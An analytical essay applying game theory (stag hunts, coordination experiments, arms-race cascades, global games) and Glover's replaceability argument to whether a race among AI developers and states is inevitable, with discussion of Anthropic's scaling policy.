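When a game has two equilibria, theorists need a further rule to predict which one people will reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two such rules in a general theory published in 1988. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if everyone does better in it than in the other, as with mutual restraint in a stag hunt. In a game like this one, an equilibrium is risk dominant if a player who thought the other side equally likely to race or show restraint would play their part in it. So restraint is risk dominant when the tipping probability is above one half, and racing is risk dominant when it is below. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, restraint is both payoff dominant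 and risk dominant. In the American example, restraint is still payoff dominant, but racing is risk dominant, which makes it the safer choice.

People in laboratory experiments often don't give payoff dominance the priority that Harsanyi and Selten gave it. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled the results of eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants, then ran a new one in which students played sixteen stag hunts side by side for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. "Stag" corresponds to restraint here and "hare" to racing. Each player always earned 90 points if both chose stag and 60 if both chose hare, but the payoffs for mismatched choices varied by game. By the last round, only 9% of students chose stag in the game with the lowest tipping probability (also 9%), while nearly all did in the game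 with the highest (77%).

Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's rules predicted the games in between very well. In one game with a tipping probability of 57%, stag was both the better outcome and the safer choice. More than 90% of the students in one session came to choose it, but in another session with the same payoffs and instructions, the share fell below 20%. This is about the closest the evidence comes to showing that expectations alone can decide an outcome, though Dal Bó and colleagues inferred the expectations from people's choices rather than measuring them directly.

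Students also chose stag far more often when they played a single game than when they played the same game alongside fifteen others. The experiments are therefore a poor basis for predicting how governments with a given tipping probability would behave. A higher tipping probability made restraint more common without guaranteeing it, and that finding does carry over.

### One racer among many

Alder and Birch each had only one rival. Suppose instead that Alder has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to hold back, and that one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everybody. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten rivals it is about 35%. If Alder's tipping probability is one half, it will hold back with six rivals but race with seven, even though it still thinks each one is 90% likely to hold back. If its tipping probability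 is two thirds, it will hold back with ten rivals but race with eleven.

Both assumptions are harsh. Companies that watch one another, or that have signed the same agreement, are likely to either all hold back or all race, and then extra rivals matter less. One small racer also may not ruin everything. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) analyses a version of the game in which the payoff for the risky choice, here holding back, rises steadily with the number of people who make it, so a single defector does limited damage. Which version fits AI better depends on whether a lone racer could pull far ahead.

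The best-known experiments on the harsh version are reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes them in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students each picked a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for their effort on a joint task. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had picked, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7, and 70 cents if everyone picked 1. A student who picked 7 when somebody else picked 1 earned 10 cents. The students could not talk, and after each round they learned only the lowest number.

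For a student choosing only between 7 and 1, the tipping probability is one half, as in the simple stag hunt. But in a group of sixteen, each of the other fifteen students must be more than 95% likely to pick 7 for there to be an even chance that they all do.

Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were picking 1. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011), in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, add that the lowest number never rose above 4 in any of the seven groups, and that in two groups it was 1 in every round.

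Van Huyck and his colleagues then removed the charge for picking a high number, so trusting the others could no longer cost the students money. In the first round without it, 84% of the students picked 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the researchers restored the charge, 84% were picking 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood that 7 was best for everyone, but they gave up on it when they could lose money by being wrong about the others.

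Pairs did much better when the partners stayed together. With the original payoffs, 90% of the students in fixed pairs reached 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters gave everyone a new partner each round, the choices showed no clear trend, so small groups were not enough on their own. Crawford thinks that students in fixed pairs picked high numbers partly to influence what their partner would do next. He also calls the beliefs people bring to these games "self-confirming", because people trust small groups and distrust large ones, and their distrust then makes the large ones fail.

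Van Huyck and colleagues later ran a similar game in which pay depended on the group's middle number instead of its lowest, so one cautious player could no longer drag everyone down. With minor exceptions, the groups settled on the middle number from the opening round, so the students' first guesses about one another decided where they ended up.

A large group can also keep coordinating if it starts small. In a 2006 experiment that Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit review, Weber began with pairs and added newcomers slowly, and some of the groups kept making high choices once they were large. They also review an experiment by Brandts and Cooper in which a bonus for coordinating got failing groups to succeed, but a large bonus worked no better than a small one. One explanation is that the bonus mattered less as pay than as a reason to expect the others to try again.

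The leading AI developers are closer to a small, fixed group than to sixteen strangers who cannot talk to each other. There are few of them, they deal with one another year after year, and they can talk. But they have less information than the students, who always learned the lowest number after each round. A developer may not find out that a rival has been racing until the rival releases the result.

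### Where beliefs about a rival matter

The examples so far begin with payoffs that somebody chose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the payoffs from assumptions about the technology and works out which game results. Its support for a moratorium is not independent of the earlier arguments. Dung is a co-author, and two other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

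In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loser gets between 0 and 1, depending on how large the winner's advantage is. The states may be level or one may be ahead, and how reliably the stronger state wins is somewhat uncertain. Losing control of superintelligence would harm both states, no matter who built it. This harm can exceed 1 in the model, because the end of civilisation could be far worse than victory is good.

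In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, and a state that wins after pausing has none. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But those researchers were estimating the danger from AI in general, not comparing a hasty project with a careful one, and few of them would say that a careful project has no risk. The 15% also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so a more reckless racer is automatically faster in this model.

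Four kinds of situation come out of the model:

- In Safe Harmony, losing control would be so costly that both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears a disaster. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has the most to lose from an accident, while the weaker state races because cutting corners is its only hope.
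- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.

Of these games, only Trust has two equilibria, so it is the only one where beliefs about the rival decide the outcome. In Subversion, for example, the leader pauses even though it fully expects its rival to race.

Their formulas give the size of each region when the two states are level, the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low. Preemption covers every case in which the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Trust covers the cases between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony covers those above. The Trust region narrows as one state pulls ahead, and it disappears once the leader would have roughly a 79% chance of winning if both made the same choice, so a self-fulfilling race is most plausible between states that are nearly level.

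Other beliefs also matter because they move states from one region to another. A government that becomes more afraid of losing control could move from Preemption into Trust without changing its opinion of its rival. Roussel and colleagues think this is happening, and cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several governments have set up. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump made dominance in AI official policy, so it is weak evidence of what the US government fears now.

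They also find that greater uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. If they double it, Trust shrinks to costs between about 0.8 and 2.2, and Safe Harmony covers all higher costs. They interpret this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which would mean that confident talk of its arrival encourages racing even among people who have no view about their rivals. The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion, because one of the two states always builds superintelligence in this model, even when both pause, and the uncertainty is about which of them it will be. A pause here means building it later and more carefully, so the model can be used only to study how recklessly states build superintelligence.

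Within Trust, the more a government fears the technology, the more it can suspect its rival and still pause. The two level states, with the original low uncertainty, are an example. If a government thinks losing control would be four times as bad as a safe victory would be good, it will pause unless it puts the chance of its rival racing above 69%. If it thinks losing control would be only twice as bad, that threshold falls to 21%.

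## How can a small doubt push everyone into racing?

A government that knows its own tipping probability still has to estimate how likely its rival is to race. The rival is making the same estimate about it, so each has to consider what the other fears. Alder may want to hold back and believe that Birch does too, but it may still race if it thinks Birch doesn't trust it, because a frightened Birch would race.

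### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1980), an American economist, described this kind of fear in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot. Schelling saw the same danger in nuclear surprise attack, where each side could reason, "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must".

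Schelling asked whether a small temptation to attack could grow in this way between two rational players, and his first model suggested that it couldn't. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, 0 if both attack and −0.5 if only the other attacks, so the tipping probability is one half. Each side also has some chance of attacking through madness or accident, and both sides know exactly how large that chance is. If it is 20% for each, neither attacks on purpose, and each can see that the other has no reason to. If it is 80% for one side, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. In this model, fear of the other side's fear leads to a deliberate attack only if the known risk of madness or accident is already high enough to make one side attack.

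He found the growing fear he was looking for when he included nervous people, who are more likely to shoot when more frightened, and governments with imperfect warning systems. A government that acts on weaker evidence of an attack will miss fewer enemy planes but mistake more seagulls for planes. When danger rises, each side has a reason to act on weaker evidence. That makes each more likely to attack by mistake, which raises the danger again. AI companies have similarly imperfect evidence when they judge a rival's progress from rumours and job advertisements. A company that feels threatened will probably speed up in response to weaker rumours, and its rival will then hear true reports that it has done so.

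### The price of coming second

Political scientists call a related problem the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) defined it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. For example, a navy strong enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid its neighbours' coasts, whatever the country built it for. Similarly, a laboratory may build a stronger model only to avoid being dominated, but that model could also help it dominate others.

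Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memo's author never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build one. Someone who assumes a rival's AI project is inevitable leaves out the same possibility.

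Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side does not. In his example, a stag hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat that day may well go after a rabbit even if he trusts his companions, because he would starve if he were wrong about them. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Its supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Two people could agree about what the Soviets were likely to do and still disagree about the programme, if they disagreed about how bad it would be to come second.

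If a state would lose little by letting its rival move first, it can wait to see what the rival does before responding, so it doesn't have to act on suspicion. It also looks less threatening while it waits.

### From one racer in ten to everybody

Jervis thought that spirals of mistrust occur partly because the people caught in them don't understand them. If both sides know they are in a stag hunt, and each knows that the other knows, it seems they would both choose the outcome they both like best. But Baliga and Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that people who understand the game perfectly can still end up in an arms race if neither side knows the other's costs.

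In the model, two sides decide at the same moment whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 0. Racing has drawbacks for each side, and only that side knows how large they are. They could include spending money, moral discomfort or giving up other projects. A side that races alone also gains a small advantage. A side that holds back while the other races avoids these drawbacks but suffers a loss, d, for being left behind.

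Suppose that the advantage from racing alone is 0.1 and that each side's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that the rival races. A side that races gets 0.1 × (1 − p) minus its cost, on average, and a side that holds back gets −d × p. So a side races if

cost < 0.1 × (1 − p) + d × p.

Suppose d is 1.2. A side with a cost below 0.1 races even if it is sure that its rival won't, so there is at least a 10% chance that any given rival will race. A side with a cost of 0.15 would hold back if it were sure that its rival wouldn't race. But with p at 10%, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.21, so every side with a cost below 0.21 races, including this one. The chance of facing a racer is therefore at least 21%. Putting 21% into the formula gives 33%, and repeating this step raises the figure until it reaches 100%.

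| Step of reasoning | Share that races if d is 1.2 | Share that races if d is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 21% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 22% |
| 4 | 46% | 25% |
| 5 | 61% | 28% |
| 6 | 77% | 29% |
| 7 | 95% | 31% |
| 8 | 100% | 31% |
| Where it ends | 100% | 33% |

Each side can work through these steps of the argument before it does anything, so the whole cascade could happen in one afternoon's meeting. A side with a cost of 0.9 has a tipping probability of 73%, so fear of determined racers, who make up only a tenth of its possible rivals, wouldn't be enough to make it race. It races because it expects to meet a side much like itself that is racing out of fear.

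Whenever both costs are above 0.1, which happens 81% of the time, both sides would most prefer to hold back together, yet they race. Making determined racers rarer doesn't prevent this. If the advantage from racing alone were 0.01 instead of 0.1, only 1% of sides would be determined racers, but the cascade would still reach 100%, in eighteen steps instead of eight.

With d at 0.8, the process stops when one third of the sides are racing. Fear has still more than tripled the number of racers, but most sides hold back. In this example, the final share is 0.1 / (1.1 − d) as long as d is below 1, so it is 17% when d is 0.5 and 50% when d is 0.9. Once d reaches 1, everybody races. A small core of determined racers can therefore lead everyone to race, but only if being left behind is bad enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring lasting power, which supports a low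 d. Lehane's warnings about China overtaking America support a high one.

The 2004 paper assumes that being left behind is worse than any possible cost of racing, which rules out a d of 0.8. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) extended the analysis to include "dominant strategy doves", who hold back whatever the rival does. When d is 0.8, these are the 20% of sides with costs above 0.8, and they set off a spiral in the other direction. Suppose everyone starts out sure that the rival will race. Only 80% of sides would then race, so the chance of facing a racer is at most 80%. At 80%, only 66% would race, then 56%, and so on down to the same one third, so a pessimist who reasons carefully enough reaches the same forecast as an equally careful optimist.

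### When the first guess matters again

In both examples, the payoffs and the spread of costs determine how many sides race, whatever anyone believed at the start. Initial beliefs do matter if low costs are rare. Suppose that d is again 1.2, but the share of sides with costs below any number is the square of that number, so only 1% have costs below 0.1 and only 25% have costs below 0.5. Starting from the 1% who are determined to race, the process stops at about 1.3%, because so few other sides have costs low enough for such a small risk of a rival racing to make them race too. But if everyone expects everyone else to race, they all do, since being left behind costs more than racing could. If both sides start out thinking the chance of a rival racing is above about 63%, their reasoning raises it until both are certain to race. If they start below that, the chance settles at about 1.3%.

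Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" separates the two kinds of case. It holds if, for every possible cost c, the share of sides with costs at or below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. When the condition holds, everybody races in the only equilibrium. When it fails, and the gain from racing alone is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some sides hold back. So the belief that a race is inevitable can matter most where few developers are keen to race but all of them would hate to be left behind.

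The cascade depends on costs being secret. With d at 1.2 and costs spread evenly, suppose that only Birch's cost becomes public, and that it is above 0.21. Holding back can then be Birch's best choice despite the 10% chance that Alder is a determined racer. Alder knows this, so it can hold back too unless it is one. A race is still possible, because each would race if it expected the other to, but it is no longer the only equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talk can have much the same effect when determined racers are rare, even though both sides can lie.

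The sides in the model understand their situation, and they race out of justified fear. When the multiplier condition holds, being more hopeful would not have prevented the race, because any side that worked through the steps would have lost that hope.

### Global games

Economists have found a second way in which doubt can leave only one outcome. In an ordinary stag hunt, the exact payoffs are common knowledge. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied games in which each player instead sees the payoffs with a small private error, which they called global games. They proved that in games with two players and two choices, rational players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. In a stag hunt between identical sides, that equilibrium is restraint only if the tipping probability is above one half.

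In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) explain the proof with an example about investors that works just as well for racing. Suppose a side gets 0 if it races. If it holds back, it gets t when its rival also holds back and t − 1 when its rival races. Between 0 and 1, t is the tipping probability. If t is below 0, a side does better to race whatever its rival does, and if t is above 1, it does better to hold back. Each side knows t only through its own slightly wrong estimate.

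A side whose estimate is below 0 races. A side whose estimate is just above 0 sees nearly an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 0 and that the rival will therefore race. It can tolerate almost no risk of that, so it races too. Sides with slightly higher estimates then have to worry about this side, and the fear spreads upwards until it reaches one half. A side on the boundary between racing and holding back thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so it sees an even chance of facing a racer. That risk is too high only for sides whose tipping probability is below one half. Confidence spreads downwards from 1 in the same way and also stops at one half.

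So if t is 0.4, and both sides know this to within about 0.01, both will race, although both would be better off if they held back. Each is practically certain that the other prefers mutual restraint, but they still race because this is not common knowledge.

Applied to the games in *The Manhattan Trap*, this theory implies that the American government with a tipping probability of 10% would always race, while states with a tipping probability of 8/9 would always hold back. Executives who call the race inevitable would change neither outcome unless they changed somebody's estimate of the payoffs. *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* argues more generally that beliefs seem independent of payoffs largely because theorists assume, for convenience, that everyone knows the payoffs and what everyone else will do. Without those assumptions, beliefs can still be self-fulfilling,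 but the payoffs determine which beliefs people hold.

Bank runs, which the paper uses as an example, give this view some support. Biggs found that mostly the weaker banks failed, whereas runs would have brought down strong and weak banks alike if depositors' fears were unrelated to how sound a bank was. Fear may still have caused some banks to fail that could otherwise have survived. A global game allows for that too, since a fall in t from 0.51 to 0.49 would hardly change the payoffs but would switch both sides from restraint to racing.

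The result depends on people having better private information than public information. Morris and Shin also consider a case in which everyone sees the same public estimate of t and then makes a private one. If the public estimate is typically wrong by 0.1, the theory guarantees a single outcome only if the private estimates are typically wrong by less than about a third of that. Otherwise there can again be several equilibria, because people can coordinate on the public estimate. Developers and governments share a lot of public information, including model releases, speeches and plans with titles like "Winning the Race", and they may know little in private about what a rival would gain by holding back. Their beliefs can therefore do more to determine the outcome than the basic theory suggests.

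The experiments by Dal Bó and colleagues support the same conclusion, since students who knew the payoffs exactly reached opposite outcomes in two sessions of the same game. This shows that expectations can still affect the outcome when everyone knows the payoffs, but it doesn't refute the theory, which is about people who are unsure of them.

### Do companies and governments behave like this?

Baliga and Sjöström doubt that global games suit most conflicts, because as the errors shrink, each side becomes almost certain of the other's payoffs, and governments seldom know their enemies that well. Their own model assumes large uncertainty, which seems closer to AI. But their 2004 model also assumes that neither side can learn anything about the other's cost from its own. That is harder to accept for AI, because much of the cost of racing is the danger of the technology, which both sides share.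 A company that finds strong evidence of danger has some reason to think that its rival has found it too. The 2009 paper allows for this link and finds that it can strengthen the spiral, because reckless sides expect reckless rivals. But if each side can guess the other's costs closely enough from its own, there may again be several equilibria.

The models also require each side to reason through many steps. If both sides stopped after three steps of the cascade, only a third of them would race. If each assumed an even chance that the other would race, 65% would. Yet people can all end up racing without thinking so far ahead. Van Huyck's students gradually lost confidence in one another as they saw the result of each round, and rival laboratories that watch each other's releases could do the same.

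Companies and governments are also made up of people who may disagree, and Schelling noticed that this could make the spiral more likely. Suppose a board votes on whether to race, and its members have different tipping probabilities. As the danger from the rival grows, more members vote to race. If attendance is random, the chance of a majority rises smoothly with the danger, so the board can behave like a nervous householder even if all its members are calm.

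All these models leave out most of what states and companies do to avoid a race. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma is usually an adequate model of relations between states, and that theorists should study how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. If the two sides could bargain freely, the one with more to lose from a race could pay the other to stay out. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, point out that this holds only under certain conditions, including that the parties can pay each other without restriction and know each other's payoffs. Developers who keep their plans secret don't meet the second condition, so bargaining is only a partial answer to the cascade.

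Timing is probably a more serious objection. In the models, both sides choose once, at the same time, whereas AI developers make new decisions every month. If Alder could see Birch start to race and still catch up, it would have little reason to race first. A large data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to hide, which makes waiting safer. A better training method is much easier to hide, and Alder might learn of it only when Birch released the resulting model. Waiting also doesn't protect Alder if Birch later changes its mind. Jervis notes that leaders who sincerely want to keep things as they are cannot bind their successors, a problem that the hunters in Rousseau's example don't have.

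Fear can also make a side back down, as in the game of chicken. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that aggression provokes more aggression when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, they find, it makes the other side back down. Someone who thinks a race to superintelligence would probably kill everyone should therefore expect less of a spiral than someone who thinks it would only be expensive.

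Even the global games result becomes less useful when there are more than two companies and more than two speeds to choose from. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that small private errors still leave a single outcome in games where each player has more reason to act boldly when others do. But that outcome may depend on fine details of the errors. No one could measure those details for AI companies, so an outsider might know that only one outcome was possible and still be unable to predict it.

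The assumption that matters most for claims of inevitability is that everyone knows how common determined racers are. Nobody knows this about AI developers, and people who say that a rival will build advanced AI "regardless of us" are making a claim about it. In the example where d is 0.8 and costs are spread evenly, a third of sides race. If a false rumour persuades both sides that there is also a one in five chance that the other will race at any cost, and both know that the other has heard it, each side puts the chance of its rival racing at 64%. The share that actually races rises from 33% to 55%. Much of that racing is a response to determined rivals who don't exist. But a company that believed the rumour would see its rival race more often than not, and would have no easy way to tell whether the rival was determined or only afraid.

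## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

A company that thinks its rivals are determined to build advanced AI may conclude that it does no harm by building it too. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and it defends its own work in this way. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, calls this work a "calculated bet": "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Written out in steps, the argument is:

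1. Our rivals will build advanced AI regardless of what we do.
2. So holding back would not change whether anyone builds it.
3. We would build it more safely than our rivals, or use it better.
4. So we should build it.

This is a replaceability argument, because it relies on somebody else being ready to do the same work. That alone would show only that building AI does no harm, but the claim about safety makes building it start to look like a duty.

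### The case for going ahead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he thought AI worth working on despite the danger because the risk of disaster isn't fixed. It depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. So a developer that can't affect whether AI is built can still affect how it is built. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had written that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* applies the same reasoning to states, arguing that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules.

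According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

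Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments, because there may be a long period in which a developer can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in those months would probably have seemed to be raising a false alarm.

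Karnofsky doesn't rule out a pause meant as a warning, if the evidence and political conditions were right. His argument is better than the bare claim that AI is coming anyway, because he gives reasons to expect that rivals would either not respond to a pause or respond badly.

### What "regardless" has to mean

Suppose Birch can now see what Alder does before choosing. Let q1 be the probability that Birch races if Alder races, and q0 the probability that Birch races if Alder holds back. The claim that Birch will race "regardless" means that q0 and q1 are equal.

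In the prisoner's dilemma with the more dangerous race, N = 3, UR = 4, R = 1 and UN = 0. If q1 is 0.9, racing is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 to Alder, and holding back is worth (1 − q0) × 3. If q0 is also 0.9, holding back is worth only 0.3, so Alder should race. But if q0 is 0.3, holding back is worth 2.1. Holding back is the better choice whenever q0 is below about 0.57.

Racing is dominant in this game, which means it is Alder's better choice if Birch's choice is fixed. But here Alder's choice affects Birch's, so holding back can be better. With these payoffs, Alder should hold back if doing so lowers the chance that Birch races by more than about 33 percentage points, whatever that chance was to begin with.

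| Payoffs (N, UR, R, UN), with q1 = 0.9 | Value of racing | Holding back is better if q0 is below |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 4, 2, 0) | 2.2 | 0.27 |
| The same with a more dangerous race (3, 4, 1, 0) | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| Stag hunt with gains from cooperation (5, 3, 1, 0) | 1.2 | 0.76 |

If Birch can respond to what Alder does, Alder's choice partly determines whether there is a race at all. A more dangerous race therefore gives Alder more reason to hold back, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

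But Birch would not match Alder's restraint if it had the same payoffs as Alder and chose only once. It would get 4 by racing after Alder holds back and 3 by also holding back, so it would race, and q0 would be 1. For q0 to be low, Birch must either have different payoffs or expect to face Alder again. Suppose they play many rounds, and Alder will race forever if Birch ever races while Alder holds back. By racing, Birch would gain 1 in the first round but lose 2 in every later one. Birch does better to hold back as long as it cares about each round at least a third as much as the one before.

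Developers who release new models every few months are roughly in a contest with repeated rounds, where each can retaliate later. The last stretch before superintelligence would be different if the winner could then dominate everyone else, because the loser would have no later round in which to retaliate. "They will build it regardless" is therefore more believable about that last stretch than about the years before it.

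Birch also has to notice that Alder is holding back. If it doesn't, it will presumably act as though Alder were racing. If q0 is 0.3 when Birch notices and 0.9 when it doesn't, Alder should hold back only if the chance of Birch noticing is above 56%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that frontier AI may still need large computing clusters, which are fairly easy to monitor, though more efficient algorithms could make the work easier to hide. Birch needs time to respond as well, so Alder would be stopping too late if Birch were only a month from finishing its own system.

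Restraint is harder to justify for a company with many competitors than for a state with one. Suppose Alder has several rivals like Birch, each 90% likely to race if Alder does and 30% likely if it doesn't. If they decide independently and a single racer is enough to undo the benefit of restraint, holding back is barely better than racing with three rivals (an expected value of 1.03 against 1.00) and clearly worse with four (0.72 against 1.00). Each rival is as responsive to Alder as before, but Alder now needs all of them to hold back.

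### Would rivals respond?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state makes its opponents "substantially less likely" to race by not racing itself. Racing can persuade an opponent that it must race too or face domination, and that mutual restraint was never possible. A state that isn't racing can also do more to keep its opponent from racing, for example by offering inspections, shared safety research or an agreement with penalties for breaking it. Threatening to sabotage a rival's project might also work, but they worry that this could lead to military escalation. A company has few of these tools, so the argument is stronger for the United States than for Anthropic.

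They don't estimate how much less likely "substantially" means. In the case above, the drop would have to be more than 33 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from setting an example. But rivals also have their own reasons to race. A company may want revenue and a government may want military strength, even if a competitor slows down. If those reasons are strong enough, q0 and q1 are nearly the same. If Karnofsky is right about the companies just behind the frontier, q0 could even be higher than q1. This can happen in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the weaker state sometimes races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to win.

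*On Inevitability* answers the argument that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't by pointing out that Chinese leaders can understand the danger as well as Americans can. If superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone, China has a selfish reason not to build it. This reply works only if the Chinese government comes to share this view of the danger. If it understands the risks but judges them to be moderate, it could still race.

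Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers build regardless of one another. The July 2026 version makes promises that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with similarly capable models has contained the risk, it promises to delay until it matches them. A player in a stag hunt behaves this way. Anthropic is the "someone else" its rivals would point to, and it says it would hold back if they did.

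If OpenAI and Google made the same promises, each company would be waiting for strong evidence about the others. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in. Three careful companies could therefore all keep going, each truthfully saying that it had seen no proof of the others' restraint. Either one company has to act first or they have to find a way to act together, and Anthropic favours acting together. Fudan University describes a proposal in which Anthropic called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause jointly, and argued that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. But the replaceability argument as it stands requires that a pause by one laboratory accomplish nothing, which is a stronger claim.

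There is some evidence that developers' precautions spread. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky's explanation is that officials find it much easier to require what developers already do, and care a great deal about not slowing the industry down. This is good evidence that precautions spread when they demand little of developers, but little evidence about whether a pause would. Although *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, rivals give up very little by praising a proposal.

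### The chemical weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The paper, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover finds this argument hard to dismiss because he judges actions by their consequences, but he also notes that a hired killer could make the same argument.

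Glover thinks asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help, because once the question includes the fact that a replacement is waiting, it gives the same answer as asking what happens if this one scientist takes the job. He isn't persuaded by appeals to fairness either, because failing to do one's share doesn't always burden others the way it does when someone stops pushing a stalled car. Someone who doesn't vote, for example, makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, replies that people who care about fairness think it wrong not to do one's share even when nobody else suffers for it. That dispute matters less for AI, because a developer that races while others hold back does make them worse off.

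Glover thinks the side effects of taking the job often defeat the excuse. If the scientist refuses, he can do something useful instead, which the person who replaces him might not have done. Taking the job also makes the work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, whereas if he refuses on principle he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work as slowly as he can get away with, he will have to deceive people every day, and that habit may spread to the rest of his life.

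Some side effects reinforce themselves, as in Merton's bank run. Glover calls these spirals, and one of his examples is a run on a currency. A seller who says "it will collapse whatever I do" may be nearly right about the effect of his own sale, but his sale is still one of those that cause the collapse. A developer that races because everyone else is racing is in a similar position.

Glover accepts that the excuse is sometimes good. His example is an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. But a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. The leading AI developers are much closer to Russell. Karpf judged in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the race, and the other companies would very likely notice if the leader refused.

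The comparison with the scientist also makes the developers' choice look more defensible than it is. If he turns down the job, one other person takes it, but a new AI company adds to the number of laboratories. If the company had never opened, some, but probably not all, of its researchers and chips would have gone to competitors, who would have had one fewer rival to fear.

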